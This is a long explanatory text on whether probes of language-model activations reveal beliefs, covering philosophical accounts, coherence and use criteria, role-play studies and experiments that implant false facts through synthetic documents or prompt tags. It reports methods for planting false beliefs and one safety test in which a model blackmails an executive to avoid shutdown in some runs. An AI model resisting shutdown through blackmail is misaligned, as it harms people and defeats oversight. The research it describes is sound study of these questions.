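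## When a decoded signal counts as a belief

Even if a probe passes the controls, transfers to new material and finds a direction that changes the model's answers when researchers edit it, whether the probe has found a belief depends on what a belief is. Philosophers disagree about that, and the probe's results are much better evidence of belief on some of their accounts than on others.

### What it takes to believe something

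Representationalists, such as Jerry Fodor and Fred Dretske, think a system can believe that *carne* means meat only if it has an internal state that represents this fact and plays the right causal role in the rest of the system. Probes are most useful on this account because they can locate a candidate for that state. But a truth direction would be only part of the belief, because at most it marks a sentence as true. The content of the sentence must be represented elsewhere in the activations.

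Dispositionalists hold that believing something means being disposed to behave as if it were true. For example, a model that believes *carne* means "meat" would leave it off a meat-free shopping list. On this account, a signal in the activations isn't itself a belief, however well it predicts truth. A probe could suggest how the model would behave in untested situations, but researchers would still need to test some of them.

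Interpretationists, such as Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, hold that a system has beliefs and desires if these best explain its behaviour as a whole. Beliefs and desires have to be inferred together. A shopping assistant that leaves out *carne* might believe that the word means meat and want to please a vegetarian, or believe that it means cheese and want to avoid dairy. We can tell these apart only by looking at a wider pattern of choices, and a probe's output is at best a clue to that pattern. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) take a similar approach, measuring how well a belief inferred from a model's behaviour predicts its outputs. They conclude that these predictions are generally better for more capable models, and that it is useful to describe highly capable models as having beliefs.

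In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) assess language models against several of these theories. They argue that the models have real internal representations, citing probing and intervention studies, and findings that text-only models arrange colour words in a structure similar to human judgements of colour. But beliefs also need to guide action, and they find the evidence for this inconclusive. Coding agents make plans, test their work and change course when something fails, and this behaviour is easy to describe in terms of beliefs and desires. However, users set the agents' goals, and each session typically starts without any memory of the last.

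Their most serious worry is instability, because a small change to a prompt can greatly change a model's behaviour. They suggest two replies. Each conversation might produce a separate agent with its own beliefs, or the model might have one stable goal, such as pleasing the user, and say things it doesn't believe to achieve it. If the second reply is right, a model's words are poor evidence of its beliefs, which makes it more important to look inside the model. The instability may also be shrinking. *Do LLMs have core beliefs?*, by Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla, reports that newer flagship models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, resisted attempts to manipulate them through conversation in all five domains tested. But a model that resists pressure may still change its answer when a question is reworded.

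### Four criteria for a belief-like representation

The most detailed standard for probes comes from the two philosophers who documented the negation failures. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, begin with why the usual ways of measuring belief don't work on a language model. With people, researchers can pay for forecasts. Someone who gives a statement the probability *x* receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it turns out true and 1 − x² dollars if it turns out false. If their real confidence is *q*, the payment they should expect is

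q[1 − (1 − x)²] + (1 − q)(1 − x²) = 1 − q + q² − (x − q)²

This is highest when x = q, so anyone who wants money does best by reporting their real confidence. A language model can't receive the money and may not want it. But researchers can inspect and edit everything that happens inside the model, so Herrmann and Levinstein propose looking for beliefs there. They set out four criteria for belief, and a representation can meet each one to varying degrees.

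**Accuracy** means that the decoded beliefs are mostly true on subjects where we would expect the model to have true beliefs. We require this because beliefs are supposed to help explain why the model performs so well. Davidson similarly argued that we can interpret a stranger's language only by assuming that the stranger is mostly right about obvious things, such as whether it's raining. Herrmann and Levinstein considered requiring only that the beliefs be reasonable given the model's training data, but reasonableness is much harder to test. Accuracy isn't enough by itself, since early truth probes did well on affirmative statements but failed on their negations.

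**Coherence** requires decoded beliefs to be logically consistent, extend to combinations of statements, and stay the same when a statement is reworded. For example, the signal should classify "the cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" as both true or both false. Without coherence, we couldn't say what the model believed. A signal can be coherent without being accurate. One that tracks what is true in a fictional world where Paris is in Japan and penguins can fly could handle every negation and combination consistently while getting much of the real world wrong.

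Herrmann and Levinstein also list "true and easily verifiable" among the properties that could pass a coherence test, but this example is weaker. If a fact is hard to verify, neither the statement nor its negation is both true and easily verifiable, so both should get low probabilities. Checking whether the two probabilities add up to 1 would then expose the problem, if the test included such facts.

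**Uniformity** means that the same decoding method works across subjects. If a direction points towards truth for cities and towards falsehood for numbers, researchers could build an accurate probe for each subject, but the representation wouldn't be uniform. This matters because we'd like to read a model's beliefs on questions we don't already know the answers to. Herrmann and Levinstein call uniformity a pragmatic requirement and say that what satisfies it depends on the available methods. A better decoder could therefore make a representation count as more belief-like without any change to the model. That makes sense if we want to decide when talk of belief is useful, but less sense if we want to know whether the model had beliefs before the better decoder existed.

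**Use** means that the model relies on the representation as it would rely on a belief. In one of their imagined tests, a user is going out in the rain and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. Researchers push the activation for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was probably using that representation to give advice. This test is more demanding than checking whether the intervention changes a TRUE/FALSE label, but the right result is not always as easy to predict. A model can use true beliefs to inform people or to mislead them, depending on whether it is honest, so researchers need some idea of its goals before they can say how a change in belief should affect its behaviour.

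A signal can be accurate without meeting this criterion, as an analogy from Levinstein and Herrmann shows. Suppose your uncle's stock tips are always wrong. You can make accurate forecasts by reversing them, but your forecasts are not his beliefs, and he buys stocks according to his own. A probe's correct answers might likewise play no part in what the model does. Conversely, Marks and Tegmark's likely-text direction changed a model's answers but was a poor guide to truth on some datasets.

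The criteria apply to a model at one moment. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable the model's beliefs must be over time, so the criteria don't settle how to interpret the probe that reversed during the conversation about chakras.

### The answer key problem

Accuracy also introduces a circularity because people write the labels, so training pushes a truth probe towards the labeller's view wherever the model and the labeller disagree.

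If a model disagreed with the answer key on 50 of 1,000 statements, a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would score 95%. If the activations also contained a signal for what textbooks assert, a probe that read this signal might score 99%. Training would favour the textbook probe, and so would a researcher choosing between the two by accuracy.

Levinstein and Herrmann found a doubtful label in the dataset behind the early truth probes. The dataset includes the statement that humans have five senses: sight, smell, hearing, taste and touch. People have other senses too, such as balance. If the statement is labeled true and the model represents it as false, the probe's correct reading of the model counts as an error.

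A few such cases probably won't ruin a linear probe trained on many examples, because a strong truth signal might outweigh some bad labels. The probe's apparent mistakes would then be worth studying, because some may reflect disagreement between the model and the answer key. But you can't tell from the mistakes alone whether the model disagrees with the key or the probe misread the model.

If researchers use only undisputed statements, the model and the labeller will usually agree, so researchers can't tell from the data whose beliefs the probe tracks. The difference matters most when someone applies the probe to a disputed claim, such as that a higher minimum wage would increase unemployment. Labelling the statements with the model's own answers doesn't solve the problem, because the probe may then learn what the model says instead of what it believes. Researchers could instead teach a model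 particular falsehoods, so that they know where its beliefs should differ from the usual labels.

The same circularity affects probabilities. Suppose a model is always more confident in true statements than in false ones, but only slightly. A probe trained on that difference can give every true statement a probability of 0.99 even if the model is close to undecided, because the probability measures how well the signal predicts the answer key.

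### A test of all four criteria

Mendozza and Søgaard (2026), in *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads*, tested language models against all four of Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria. They trained linear probes, with controls, on the residual stream and on the outputs of individual attention heads. The residual stream is the vector that each layer updates and passes on. Attention heads work in parallel within a layer to bring in information from other tokens.

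| Criterion | How they tested it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Probes for truth | Strong in large models |
| Use | Steering along the probes' directions | Reliable changes in behaviour |
| Coherence | Calibrated probes and tests across datasets | Moderate |
| Uniformity | Training on varied data | Truth directions consistent across subjects |

The results were most encouraging in individual attention heads. If a few heads carry a clear truth signal, researchers can study and edit those heads specifically. But a model can have a thousand or more heads, so some may score well by luck.

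Mendozza and Søgaard argue that these findings fit some standard accounts of belief, such as minimal functionalism. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and what it causes, whatever the system is made of. On a minimal version, a state needs to play only the most basic parts of that role. A state that responds to truth, affects behaviour and works in much the same way across topics arguably does. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that, on such accounts, language models can have propositional attitudes, which are states such as believing or hoping that something is the case.

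How much the word "moderate" weakens that conclusion depends on how the incoherence is distributed across statements. Suppose a probe assigns probabilities to 100 statements and their negations, and the error for each pair is how far its probabilities are from adding up to 1. The average error is 0.1 if every pair adds up to 1.1, but also if 90 pairs add up to exactly 1 and the probe gives a probability of 1 to both members of the other ten. In the first case, the model could have a belief about every statement and the probe could be slightly off. In the second, the representation doesn't clearly show what the model believes about ten of the statements.

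Combinations of statements provide another check. If the probability of A is 0.9 and that of B is 0.8, the probability of "A and B" must lie between 0.7 and 0.8. Failures on such combinations would be weaker evidence against calling the signal a belief than failures on simple negations, since people often misjudge combined probabilities and we still say they have beliefs.

The incoherence might also come from a probe that transfers poorly, even if the model's own representations are consistent. Testing across datasets overlaps with testing for uniformity, so the two results are not fully independent. Calibration adjusts the probe's scores so that about 80% of statements scored at 0.8 are true, but it relies on the same human answer key, so it doesn't ensure that 0.8 is the model's own level of confidence.

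The behavioural study *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (2026) found that belief consistency doesn't improve with size alone. Further training on code and mathematics improved it but also led to more logical failures, so a model can improve on one measure of consistency while getting worse on another. Perfect coherence may also be too strict a requirement. *LLMs Are Not (Consistently) Bayesian* compared Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities, with the ways models update on evidence. Updates that broke the rule often led to better performance, which indicates that the models' initial probabilities matched the world poorly.

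Moderate coherence is probably enough for a minimal functionalist, who can treat belief as a matter of degree. Davidson would be harder to satisfy, because he thought that attitudes that don't fit into a largely coherent system aren't beliefs. Mendozza and Søgaard's results are therefore good evidence for belief-like representations in large models. Calling these representations beliefs requires a fairly undemanding account of belief, and steering still has to change behaviour in the way a changed belief would.

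### The case for starting with behaviour

*Interpretability (Propositional and Mechanistic) Needs Behavior* (Friedman and Duede, 2026) argues that this research starts at the wrong level. Its main concern is that a representation could meet all four criteria and still not be a belief, because it might be what philosophers call acceptance. Accepting a claim means treating it as good enough to act on, whether or not you believe it. A defence lawyer, for instance, may accept for the length of a trial that a client is innocent. This acceptance guides what the lawyer says, applies across many subjects and has to be reasonably consistent.

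Beliefs should respond to evidence and stay much the same across contexts, while acceptance also depends on the practical stakes. To find out which one the lawyer has, we could ask whether they'd let the client babysit their children. Friedman and Duede argue that current probes are too coarse for this kind of distinction. It would also be hard to use them to tell whether a model has fragmented beliefs, with different beliefs coming out in different situations.

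They draw a parallel with neuroscience, where critics have argued that studying neural circuits without studying behaviour misleads researchers. Some weakly electric fish adjust their electric fields when they meet, to avoid interfering with each other. Scientists had mapped this response by applying signals to the whole fish. They realised only after watching the fish hunt that broad signals were mostly communication and that narrow ones came from prey. They then tried narrow signals and discovered a filtering mechanism they would otherwise have missed.

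For language models, Friedman and Duede recommend observing behaviour while varying the conversation, the prompt, the available tools and the training. They want severe tests, which a hypothesis would almost certainly fail if it were false. In one study they praise, researchers asked models about issues such as banning single-use plastics, then gave them a choice between disposable and reusable utensils. After the models read or debated more about the issue, both their stated views and their choices shifted. Such shifts are useful to know about before deploying a model, and Friedman and Duede point out that we can report them without deciding whether the model has beliefs.

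Behaviour alone doesn't settle what a model believes. A model that switches to reusable utensils may have changed its belief about plastic, or it may be going along with the person it just debated. A false statement could come from an honest model with a false belief or a deceptive model with a true one. More observations can rule out some explanations, but a model that adapts to its audience or detects that it's being tested could mislead researchers in many settings. Friedman and Duede accept that stated beliefs may not be real ones and that models' reports about themselves are often misleading.

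Friedman and Duede's argument works well against probes trained on lists of isolated sentences, but less well against probing in general, because researchers can use probes within severe tests. They could keep the evidence for a claim fixed and make the consequences of being wrong more serious, then keep the consequences fixed and strengthen the evidence. A signal for belief should respond mainly to the evidence, while a signal for acceptance should also respond to the consequences. Recording the model's choices at the same time would show whether the signal and the behaviour change together. Friedman and Duede rightly say that designing such a dataset would be a research task in itself, but they also allow that interpretability can contribute.

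### Other people's beliefs

Even a signal that plays the right role might represent somebody else's belief rather than the model's. To follow a story or a conversation, a model has to track what each person thinks, and these beliefs affect its output too.

Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024), in *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, probed for this in Mistral-7B. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk. A coworker then swaps it for almond milk, and Noor either sees this happen or doesn't. Each statement gets one label for whether Noor believes it and another for whether an all-knowing observer would:

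| Statement | Does Noor see the swap? | Noor's belief | The observer's belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| The pitcher contains almond milk | yes | true | true |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | yes | false | false |
| The pitcher contains almond milk | no | false | true |
| The pitcher contains oat milk | no | true | false |

The researchers trained separate probes on every attention head. Many heads predicted the observer's label accurately. Most were no better than guessing at the character's label, but a group in the middle layers exceeded 80%. They then steered the model and asked it what the character believed:

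| Edit | Right when the character sees the change | Right when the character doesn't | Right in both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 33% | 31% |
| Random direction | 97% | 33% | 32% |
| Towards the character's belief | 96% | 30% | 29% |
| Away from the observer's belief | 84% | 49% | 41% |
| Towards "true for the character, false for the observer" | 85% | 66% | 58% |

The direction for the character's belief had almost no effect, even though probes could read that belief from some heads. The combined direction in the last row helped a lot, but it made the model worse when the character did see the change. It may therefore have corrected a bias towards what is really in the pitcher, much as moving the cut-off helped Qwen3-0.6B, without making the model better at tracking who knows what.

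Zhu and colleagues take the observer's label to reflect the model's own belief, which seems wrong, or at least premature. A person who reads about Noor knows what is in the pitcher but doesn't believe the pitcher exists. The observer's label marks what is true in the story. Separating that from the model's own belief would require a story that contradicts the real world. Suppose the story is set in a France whose capital is Lyon, and one character thinks the capital is Marseille. A probe for the character's belief should indicate Marseille, a probe for truth in the story should indicate Lyon, and a probe for the model's own belief should indicate Paris.

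Later studies confirm that models represent other people's beliefs, though not very robustly. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (Bortoletto, Ruhdorfer et al., 2025) used control tasks to rule out spurious correlations and found that larger and fine-tuned models represent others' beliefs better, but that these representations are still sensitive to changes in the prompt. The review *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the representation of the all-knowing observer's view is fairly stable by comparison. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) extended the method to a model that processes video and found that many of its attention heads also captured the character's point of view.

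A probe might not show whose belief it has found. *Belief–Reality Separation Lives in Routing over a Shared Value Slot* divides the model's work into two parts. One stores a value, such as "oat milk", and the other selects a character's belief or reality, depending on the question. Swapping the part of the activations that encodes a believed value into a question about reality moved the answer 87% to 95% of the way to that value in three models. The stored value seems not to be marked as either a belief or a fact, so a probe that reads only this value could correctly find "oat milk" without revealing whether a character believes it or it is true in the story.

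The user's beliefs can cause the same confusion. *It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (2026) tested how 16 models respond when users express beliefs in different ways. Some phrasings persuaded the models more consistently than others, and smaller models and those without instruction training tended to follow the context more. As with CCS and Alice's film reviews, a rise in a probe's score after a user says "I'm sure that…" could reflect a change in the model's own belief or only its tracking of the user's opinion.

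### Playing a character without believing it

The hardest case is when the character is the model itself, as in the conversation about chakras. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) studied this case by having models play 15 historical figures and types, including Charles Darwin. It compared false claims the character would have believed, such as that the luminiferous aether transmits light waves, with false claims on similar topics the character would have rejected. A truth probe should give both kinds of claim low scores unless the role changes what the model represents as true.

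They also tested behaviour in two ways. They put a claim in the model's mouth and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." In a separate test, they asked a question whose answer depends on the claim. The models played their parts convincingly, but prompting them to adopt a character barely moved the probe's scores towards true. Stronger kinds of training had different effects on Llama 3.3 70B:

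| Training | Rise in probe score (0 = typical false statement, 1 = typical true one) | Stood by the false claim | Reasoned from it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training, a more intensive method | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Training that causes emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

In emergent misalignment, training a model on a narrow set of harmful examples, such as bad medical advice, makes it behave badly in a much wider range of situations. The 0.28 in the last row covers only the claims that moved most, those that deny or endorse historical atrocities. The two percentages cover a broader set, so the last row is only roughly comparable with the others.

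The models fine-tuned on answers in character come closest to playing a role without believing it. When challenged, they stood by 65% of the true claims that their character would have accepted but only 14% of the false ones, and they often backed down without dropping the character. Compared with the misaligned model, the model given Open Character Training stood by false claims about as often, though the probe found a smaller change. Models were more likely to stand by statements with higher probe scores, but the correlation was weak (r = 0.21).

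Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that their probe may track plausibility or coherence instead of belief, and their figures give some reason to worry that it does. After fine-tuning, the characters' false beliefs scored 0.43 on a scale where typical false statements score 0. Training had raised them by only 0.05, so they must have started at about 0.38. The model may have been unsure that such claims are false, since the aether, for example, was once respectable physics. Alternatively, the probe may have responded to how scientific the claims sound.

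These results support the role-playing interpretation of the chakras conversation, but they don't prove it. Sturgeon and colleagues used short statements and characters whose views are well known, while the chakras conversation gradually led a different model to make claims about the same subject as the test questions. Their results also show that more intensive training can turn a role into more than role-playing. On the larger model, Open Character Training lowered the probe's scores for modern truths that the character's era had rejected, and the model became more likely to deny modern facts when asked.

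## Tests on models taught known falsehoods

Researchers can test whether a truth probe detects what the model believes or what is actually true by training the model on a claim they know to be false, called an implanted fact. Suppose they teach a model that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. If the training worked and the probe detects the model's beliefs, it should classify the 450°F claim as true. The researchers also know which of the model's other answers should change, so they can compare the probe's output with the model's behaviour.

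### Writing a false fact into a model

The usual method is synthetic document fine-tuning, and Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested it in the most detail. They implanted one fact at a time into Llama 3.3 70B, in five steps:

1. Write several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true. If gravity followed an inverse cube law, for example, would a year on Earth have a different length? The description can settle such questions in advance.
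2. Have a language model list kinds of document that might exist in that world, such as news articles and textbooks, then write and revise them. Each fact got 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens.
3. Put a short marker at the start of each document, and mix in an equal number of ordinary web pages.
4. Train the model to predict this text, as in pretraining, but not to predict the marker.
5. Test the model in ordinary conversations, without the marker.

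A model trained only on documents about cake temperatures tends to bring up cakes when nobody has asked about them. The marker and the web pages reduce this side effect.

Variety in the documents also matters. When Slocum and colleagues generated the same number of documents from more distinct prompts, the model became much better at using the fact in indirectly related reasoning, though its answers to direct questions hardly changed.

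### Plausible and implausible falsehoods

The study used 24 false facts, which the researchers grouped by how strongly they conflict with what the model has already learned:

| Group | Facts | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Events after the model's training data ends | 5 | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Events before it ends | 5 | In 2022, the golfer Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf |
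| Subtle technical falsehoods | 5 | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air |
| Egregious falsehoods | 9 | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

The researchers compared document training with two methods that require less computation. One was a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. A language model wrote 20 prompts to make the false claim as convincing as possible, and the researchers kept the best. The other was AlphaEdit, which directly changes the weights that link a subject to a fact, for example to replace 350°F with 450°F.

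Slocum and colleagues call what they measured belief depth, and it has three parts. The first is generality, or whether the model uses the fact when nobody mentions it. They asked for smart-oven code, for safety rules in a commercial bakery, and for a rough estimate of a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. To measure robustness, they told the model that it had been trained on something false, asked it to find errors in text that repeated the claim, and had another model argue against it for four turns. They used probes for the third part, internal representation. This is how the methods compared:

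| Test | Persuasive prompt | AlphaEdit | Document training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | Usually | Rarely | Usually |
| Keeps to it when challenged | Often not | Often not | Usually, except for some egregious facts |
| Passes a standard truth probe | Usually | Often not | Usually, except for the most egregious facts |
| Passes an adversarial probe | No | No | Only for the most plausible facts |

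One of the false facts was that Kansas voters had approved an anti-abortion amendment in 2022. When the models were told to answer from what they really believed, the prompted model correctly answered that voters had defeated the amendment, but the document-trained model still answered that it had passed, by 52% to 48%. In a separate test on Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason before answering, up to about 1,200 tokens of reasoning did not consistently weaken the implanted facts.

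A taught falsehood that held up in one test could fail in another. The model taught the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. It would be hard to say simply whether this model believes the law.

Document-trained models also often gave up the implanted fact when a simulated web search returned the true account. But search results supporting the falsehood swayed the original model about as easily, so this is poor evidence that implanted facts are less deeply embedded than ordinary knowledge.

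Two variations bear on the difference between believing a claim and playing a role. Adding a warning to every document saying that its contents were false weakened the model's belief in only the egregious claims. But when the researchers trained the model on conversations with an instruction to pretend the claim was true, then removed the instruction, the model didn't hold the claim. Slocum and colleagues suggest that this training affected a role-playing part of the model without changing its ordinary answers. Their explanation is a guess, but the experiment shows that repeating a falsehood in training isn't always enough to implant it.

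### What the probes found

The standard truth probe was a logistic regression on the last token's activation at layer 35 of the edited model. The researchers trained it on 200 true and false statements about categories, such as whether a Colombian airline is a company or a plant. They then gave it questions with two possible answers, one true and one matching the implanted fact. They counted a success only if the probe classified the implanted answer as true and the correct one as false.

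Both document training and prompting usually passed this test. But prompted models often abandoned the claim when challenged, so the probe gave much the same result for a claim the model would defend and one it would soon drop. Adding the warning about false training during probing lowered the prompted models' scores more than those of the document-trained models. As in the conversation about chakras, the probe seems to respond partly to what the context calls for.

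The question format adds another difficulty because the probe reads the activation at the chosen answer, and that activation may encode whether the model would have given that answer. If the probe picks up this signal, its agreement with the model's answers is less informative, because both reflect the same choice. The probe also generalized poorly to statements written as ordinary conversation, often classifying false claims as true even in the original model, which had no implanted facts.

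By contrast, role-play prompts barely changed the truth probe's scores in the study by Sturgeon and colleagues. Sturgeon's team placed each statement in the user's message, whereas Slocum and colleagues placed it in the model's reply, but rescoring the statements in the model's reply made little difference. The results may differ because a prompt that argues for a claim gives the model apparent evidence, while a request to play Darwin doesn't. The two teams also trained their probes on different data, so this explanation needs a direct test.

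Slocum and colleagues ran a harder test with an adversarial probe, searching for any direction that could expose implanted facts rather than checking whether those facts look true to a probe trained on ordinary ones. They implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones into a single smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics that they hadn't implanted. They trained each linear probe on 59 of the 60 topics and tested it on the remaining one. They included the true implants so that a probe couldn't succeed just by recognising facts that came from synthetic documents.

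These probes identified most of the false facts but missed all the events dated after the model's training data and three of the five dated before it. Without the true implants in their training set, the probes identified more of the earlier events, presumably because they could also use traces of the synthetic documents.

Slocum and colleagues say that a probe's ability to distinguish a fact doesn't mean the model disbelieves it. They broke one such probe into simpler features and found that it relied partly on how normal or surprising something was. Their synthetic documents contained many more words expressing surprise than ordinary web text, so the probe may have detected the tone of the training documents.

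Some of the facts that the probes missed are better evidence of belief than others. In their summary of the study, Slocum and colleagues treat a high error rate as a sign that the model genuinely believes the implanted facts. But the model had never learned anything that contradicted the claims about later events, and even the original model found many of them plausible, so there may have been no disbelief for a probe to find. The three earlier events are stronger evidence because the documents had to overcome contrary training data.

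Training a model on documents about a false fact also makes that topic unusually prominent in its activations. *Believe It or Not* ran a small model on web text unrelated to the implanted fact, before and after training, and found that the average difference in activations still contained information about the fact. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) found the same bias, and found that training on fewer documents reduced it but also changed how strongly the model held the false fact. A probe on such a model might respond to how prominent the topic is as well as to whether a statement is true.

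When told that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, some models named the implanted fact. Models named it about as often when told that they had learned something *true*, so this prominence can be mistaken for recognition that the fact is false.

### Facts supplied in the prompt

Document training needs a new run for every set of facts. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to train one model to treat any claim in a special tag in its system prompt as its own knowledge. They trained their main model, based on Qwen3-8B, on documents about roughly 1,000 facts, with each document's fact in the tag before it. They also trained it on ordinary questions with an empty or irrelevant tag, so that it would behave normally when the tag had no bearing on the question. Then they tested it on false facts it had not seen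 in training.

They counted a response towards the "belief rate" only if the model acted on the claim and never named the prompt as its source, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000. The test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, which probably contributed to the increase. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate rose from about 16% after training on 100 facts to about 60% after 4,000.

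For comparison, Sutradhar and Roger trained 25 separate models on one fact each. The tag-trained model came close to these single-fact models on questions that required reasoning about a fact's consequences or making a rough estimate from it, except on events after its training data. On practical tasks, it cited the prompt more often than they did. The single-fact models did better on questions that assumed the true version and when they were challenged repeatedly. So a claim in the prompt can have many of the effects of document training, but the model gives it up more easily.

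The researchers then used reinforcement learning, which rewards desired responses, to discourage the model from mentioning the tag. This raised the belief rate to the level of the single-fact models on some tests. But a model could earn the same reward by learning to hide its source, without treating the claim as any more true. In one failed run, the belief rate reached 100% after the model had almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so it had few chances to mention the tag.

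Because behaviour was now suspect, Sutradhar and Roger also looked at activations. They used a Jacobian lens, which multiplies a middle-layer activation by a matrix that estimates its effect on the model's final activation, then converts the result into likely tokens. They counted how many of the top ten tokens were words such as "false" or "mistaken", in English or Chinese. Unlike a truth probe, the lens doesn't learn from statements labelled true or false, so an answer key can't shape it in the same way. These are the average counts just after the model had read the claim:

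| Model | Claim in the tag | Falsity words in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Single-fact | The false fact it had learned | 0.006 |
| Single-fact | False facts taught to other models | 0.324 |
| Tag-trained | False, and new to the model | 0.013 |
| Tag-trained | True | 0.010 |

The original model clearly registered false claims as false, but the tag-trained model did not. Consistent with this, the original model still held a false claim after two rebuttals in 0.6% of conversations, compared with 47% for the tag-trained model and 55% after reinforcement learning.

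Within the tag-trained model, though, the count did not predict which claims would survive a challenge (rank correlation 0.03). After reinforcement learning, claims with higher counts survived less often, with a moderate correlation (−0.37). So a measure that distinguishes one model from another may still be useless for identifying which claims a single model holds firmly.

Training may also have made the lens less sensitive to falsehood. When the researchers put false statements in the system prompt *without* the tag, the count was 1.74 for the original model but only 0.31 to 0.34 for the trained ones. Fitting a new lens to each trained model didn't change this. Either the trained models accept more of what they read in a system prompt, or they still reject these statements but produce fewer of the counted words. The low counts are hard to interpret without knowing which explanation is right.

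A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, gave a more discouraging result. After training on 1,000 or more facts, it acted on about 90% of new false claims, but it did so without citing the prompt in no more than 20% of cases, so it was mostly following the tag. In contrast, Slocum and colleagues found that ordinary document training worked at least as well on larger models, up to 72 billion parameters.

Sutradhar and Roger hoped to use the tag in safety tests, for instance to convince a model that a simulated situation is real. In a scenario where the 27-billion-parameter model could blackmail an executive to avoid being shut down, it did so in 8 of 120 runs with such a claim in the tag and 13 of 120 without it. That difference is too small to show an effect. Sutradhar and Roger don't claim that the model believed the claim in the tag.

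### From implanted facts to ordinary beliefs

Researchers can know what a model was taught without knowing what it believes. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that checking whether a model believes an implanted fact is essentially the same problem as checking any other belief. Role-playing and sensitivity to context are as much a concern after document training as before it. If researchers use a truth probe to confirm that the implanting worked, they can't use the implanted fact to validate that probe.

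Behavioural tests avoid this circularity if they are independent of the probe. Suppose a model uses the 450°F claim in recipes and budgets and defends it in an argument, and a probe trained on other subjects classifies the claim as true. That is good evidence that the probe can detect claims of this kind, implanted in this way. The evidence would be stronger if the probe also rejected claims that the model only repeats when prompted, which the standard probe in *Believe It or Not* often failed to do.

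Even this wouldn't show that the probe tracks truth rather than what sources usually assert. The synthetic textbooks and news articles all state the false claim, so training on them changes what the model's sources assert and perhaps also what the model believes. To separate these, researchers could train a model on documents in which most people assert a claim but careful experiments refute it, then check whether the probe classifies the claim as true or false. The model's practical decisions would provide a second check.

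Validating a probe on implanted facts does not establish that it works on beliefs from ordinary pretraining. An implanted fact is added late in training, through tens of thousands of documents that agree with one another. An ordinary fact may appear in the training data only a few times, or alongside many contradictions. Because implanted facts are more prominent, they could make a probe look more reliable than it would be on obscure facts from pretraining.

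Document training can also affect claims that the documents never mention. Sutradhar and Roger asked models whether certain invented things, such as a mineral called orrenite, were real. The average probability of "real" was 0.8% for the original model and 34% for the single-fact models. The single-fact models also produced fewer falsity words than the original when given false facts they hadn't been trained on. Learning one elaborate falsehood may therefore make a model more likely to accept others. If so, the training changed more than the belief the researchers meant to change.

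Different kinds of training may also call for different probes. Sturgeon and colleagues compared truth directions in Llama before and after the training that caused emergent misalignment. The directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.58, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle, so they trained a new probe for each fine-tuned model. A probe validated on one fine-tuned model could give wrong results on another, or on the original model, even for the same statements. Experiments that change the pretraining data more closely resemble how models ordinarily learn facts.

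## What representations reveal about training data

Suppose a probe shows that a model links Paris with France. Researchers could ask whether the training corpus often mentioned the two together, whether it contained a particular article about Paris, or whether the link would be weaker if the model had never trained on that article. These questions need different evidence. An article in the corpus may make no difference to the link if thousands of others contain the same fact. Researchers can also learn much about a corpus as a whole without being able to identify any single text in it.

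### Frequent facts and linear structure

In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) compared models' activations with word counts from the models' training data. They used 25 factual relations, such as a country's capital or a person's mother, covering about 10,000 names in total. For each fact, they counted how often the subject ("France") appeared near the correct object ("Paris"). For the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data is public, they searched about 2 trillion tokens.

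Their measure of linearity isn't a probe's accuracy. When a model completes "Miles Davis plays the", many layers of non-linear computation lead from the activation at "Miles Davis", *s*, to the final activation that produces "trumpet", *o*. The researchers checked whether a single linear map could stand in for all those layers:

o ≈ βWs + b

To find *W*, they measured how small changes in *s* change *o* for eight examples of the relation, and averaged the results. They also calculated the constant *b* from these examples, and chose a scaling factor β for each relation. If the map is good, they can use it in reverse to work out how to change the activation at "Miles Davis" so that the model answers "guitar". They call the share of such edits that succeed *causality*, and treat a relation as almost perfectly linear if its causality is above 0.9.

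Causality correlated more strongly with how often subjects and objects appeared together (r = 0.82) than with how often the subject (0.66) or the object (0.59) appeared overall. Average causality passed 0.9 once the pairs in a relation had appeared together an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. In the OLMo models, this held at checkpoints from 41 billion to 2 trillion tokens, so a relation was usually linear once it reached the threshold, even early in training.

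Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average. Causality for this relation was 44%, but OLMo-7B answered 84% of questions about it correctly after seeing a few examples. A model can therefore recall facts that a linear map doesn't capture.

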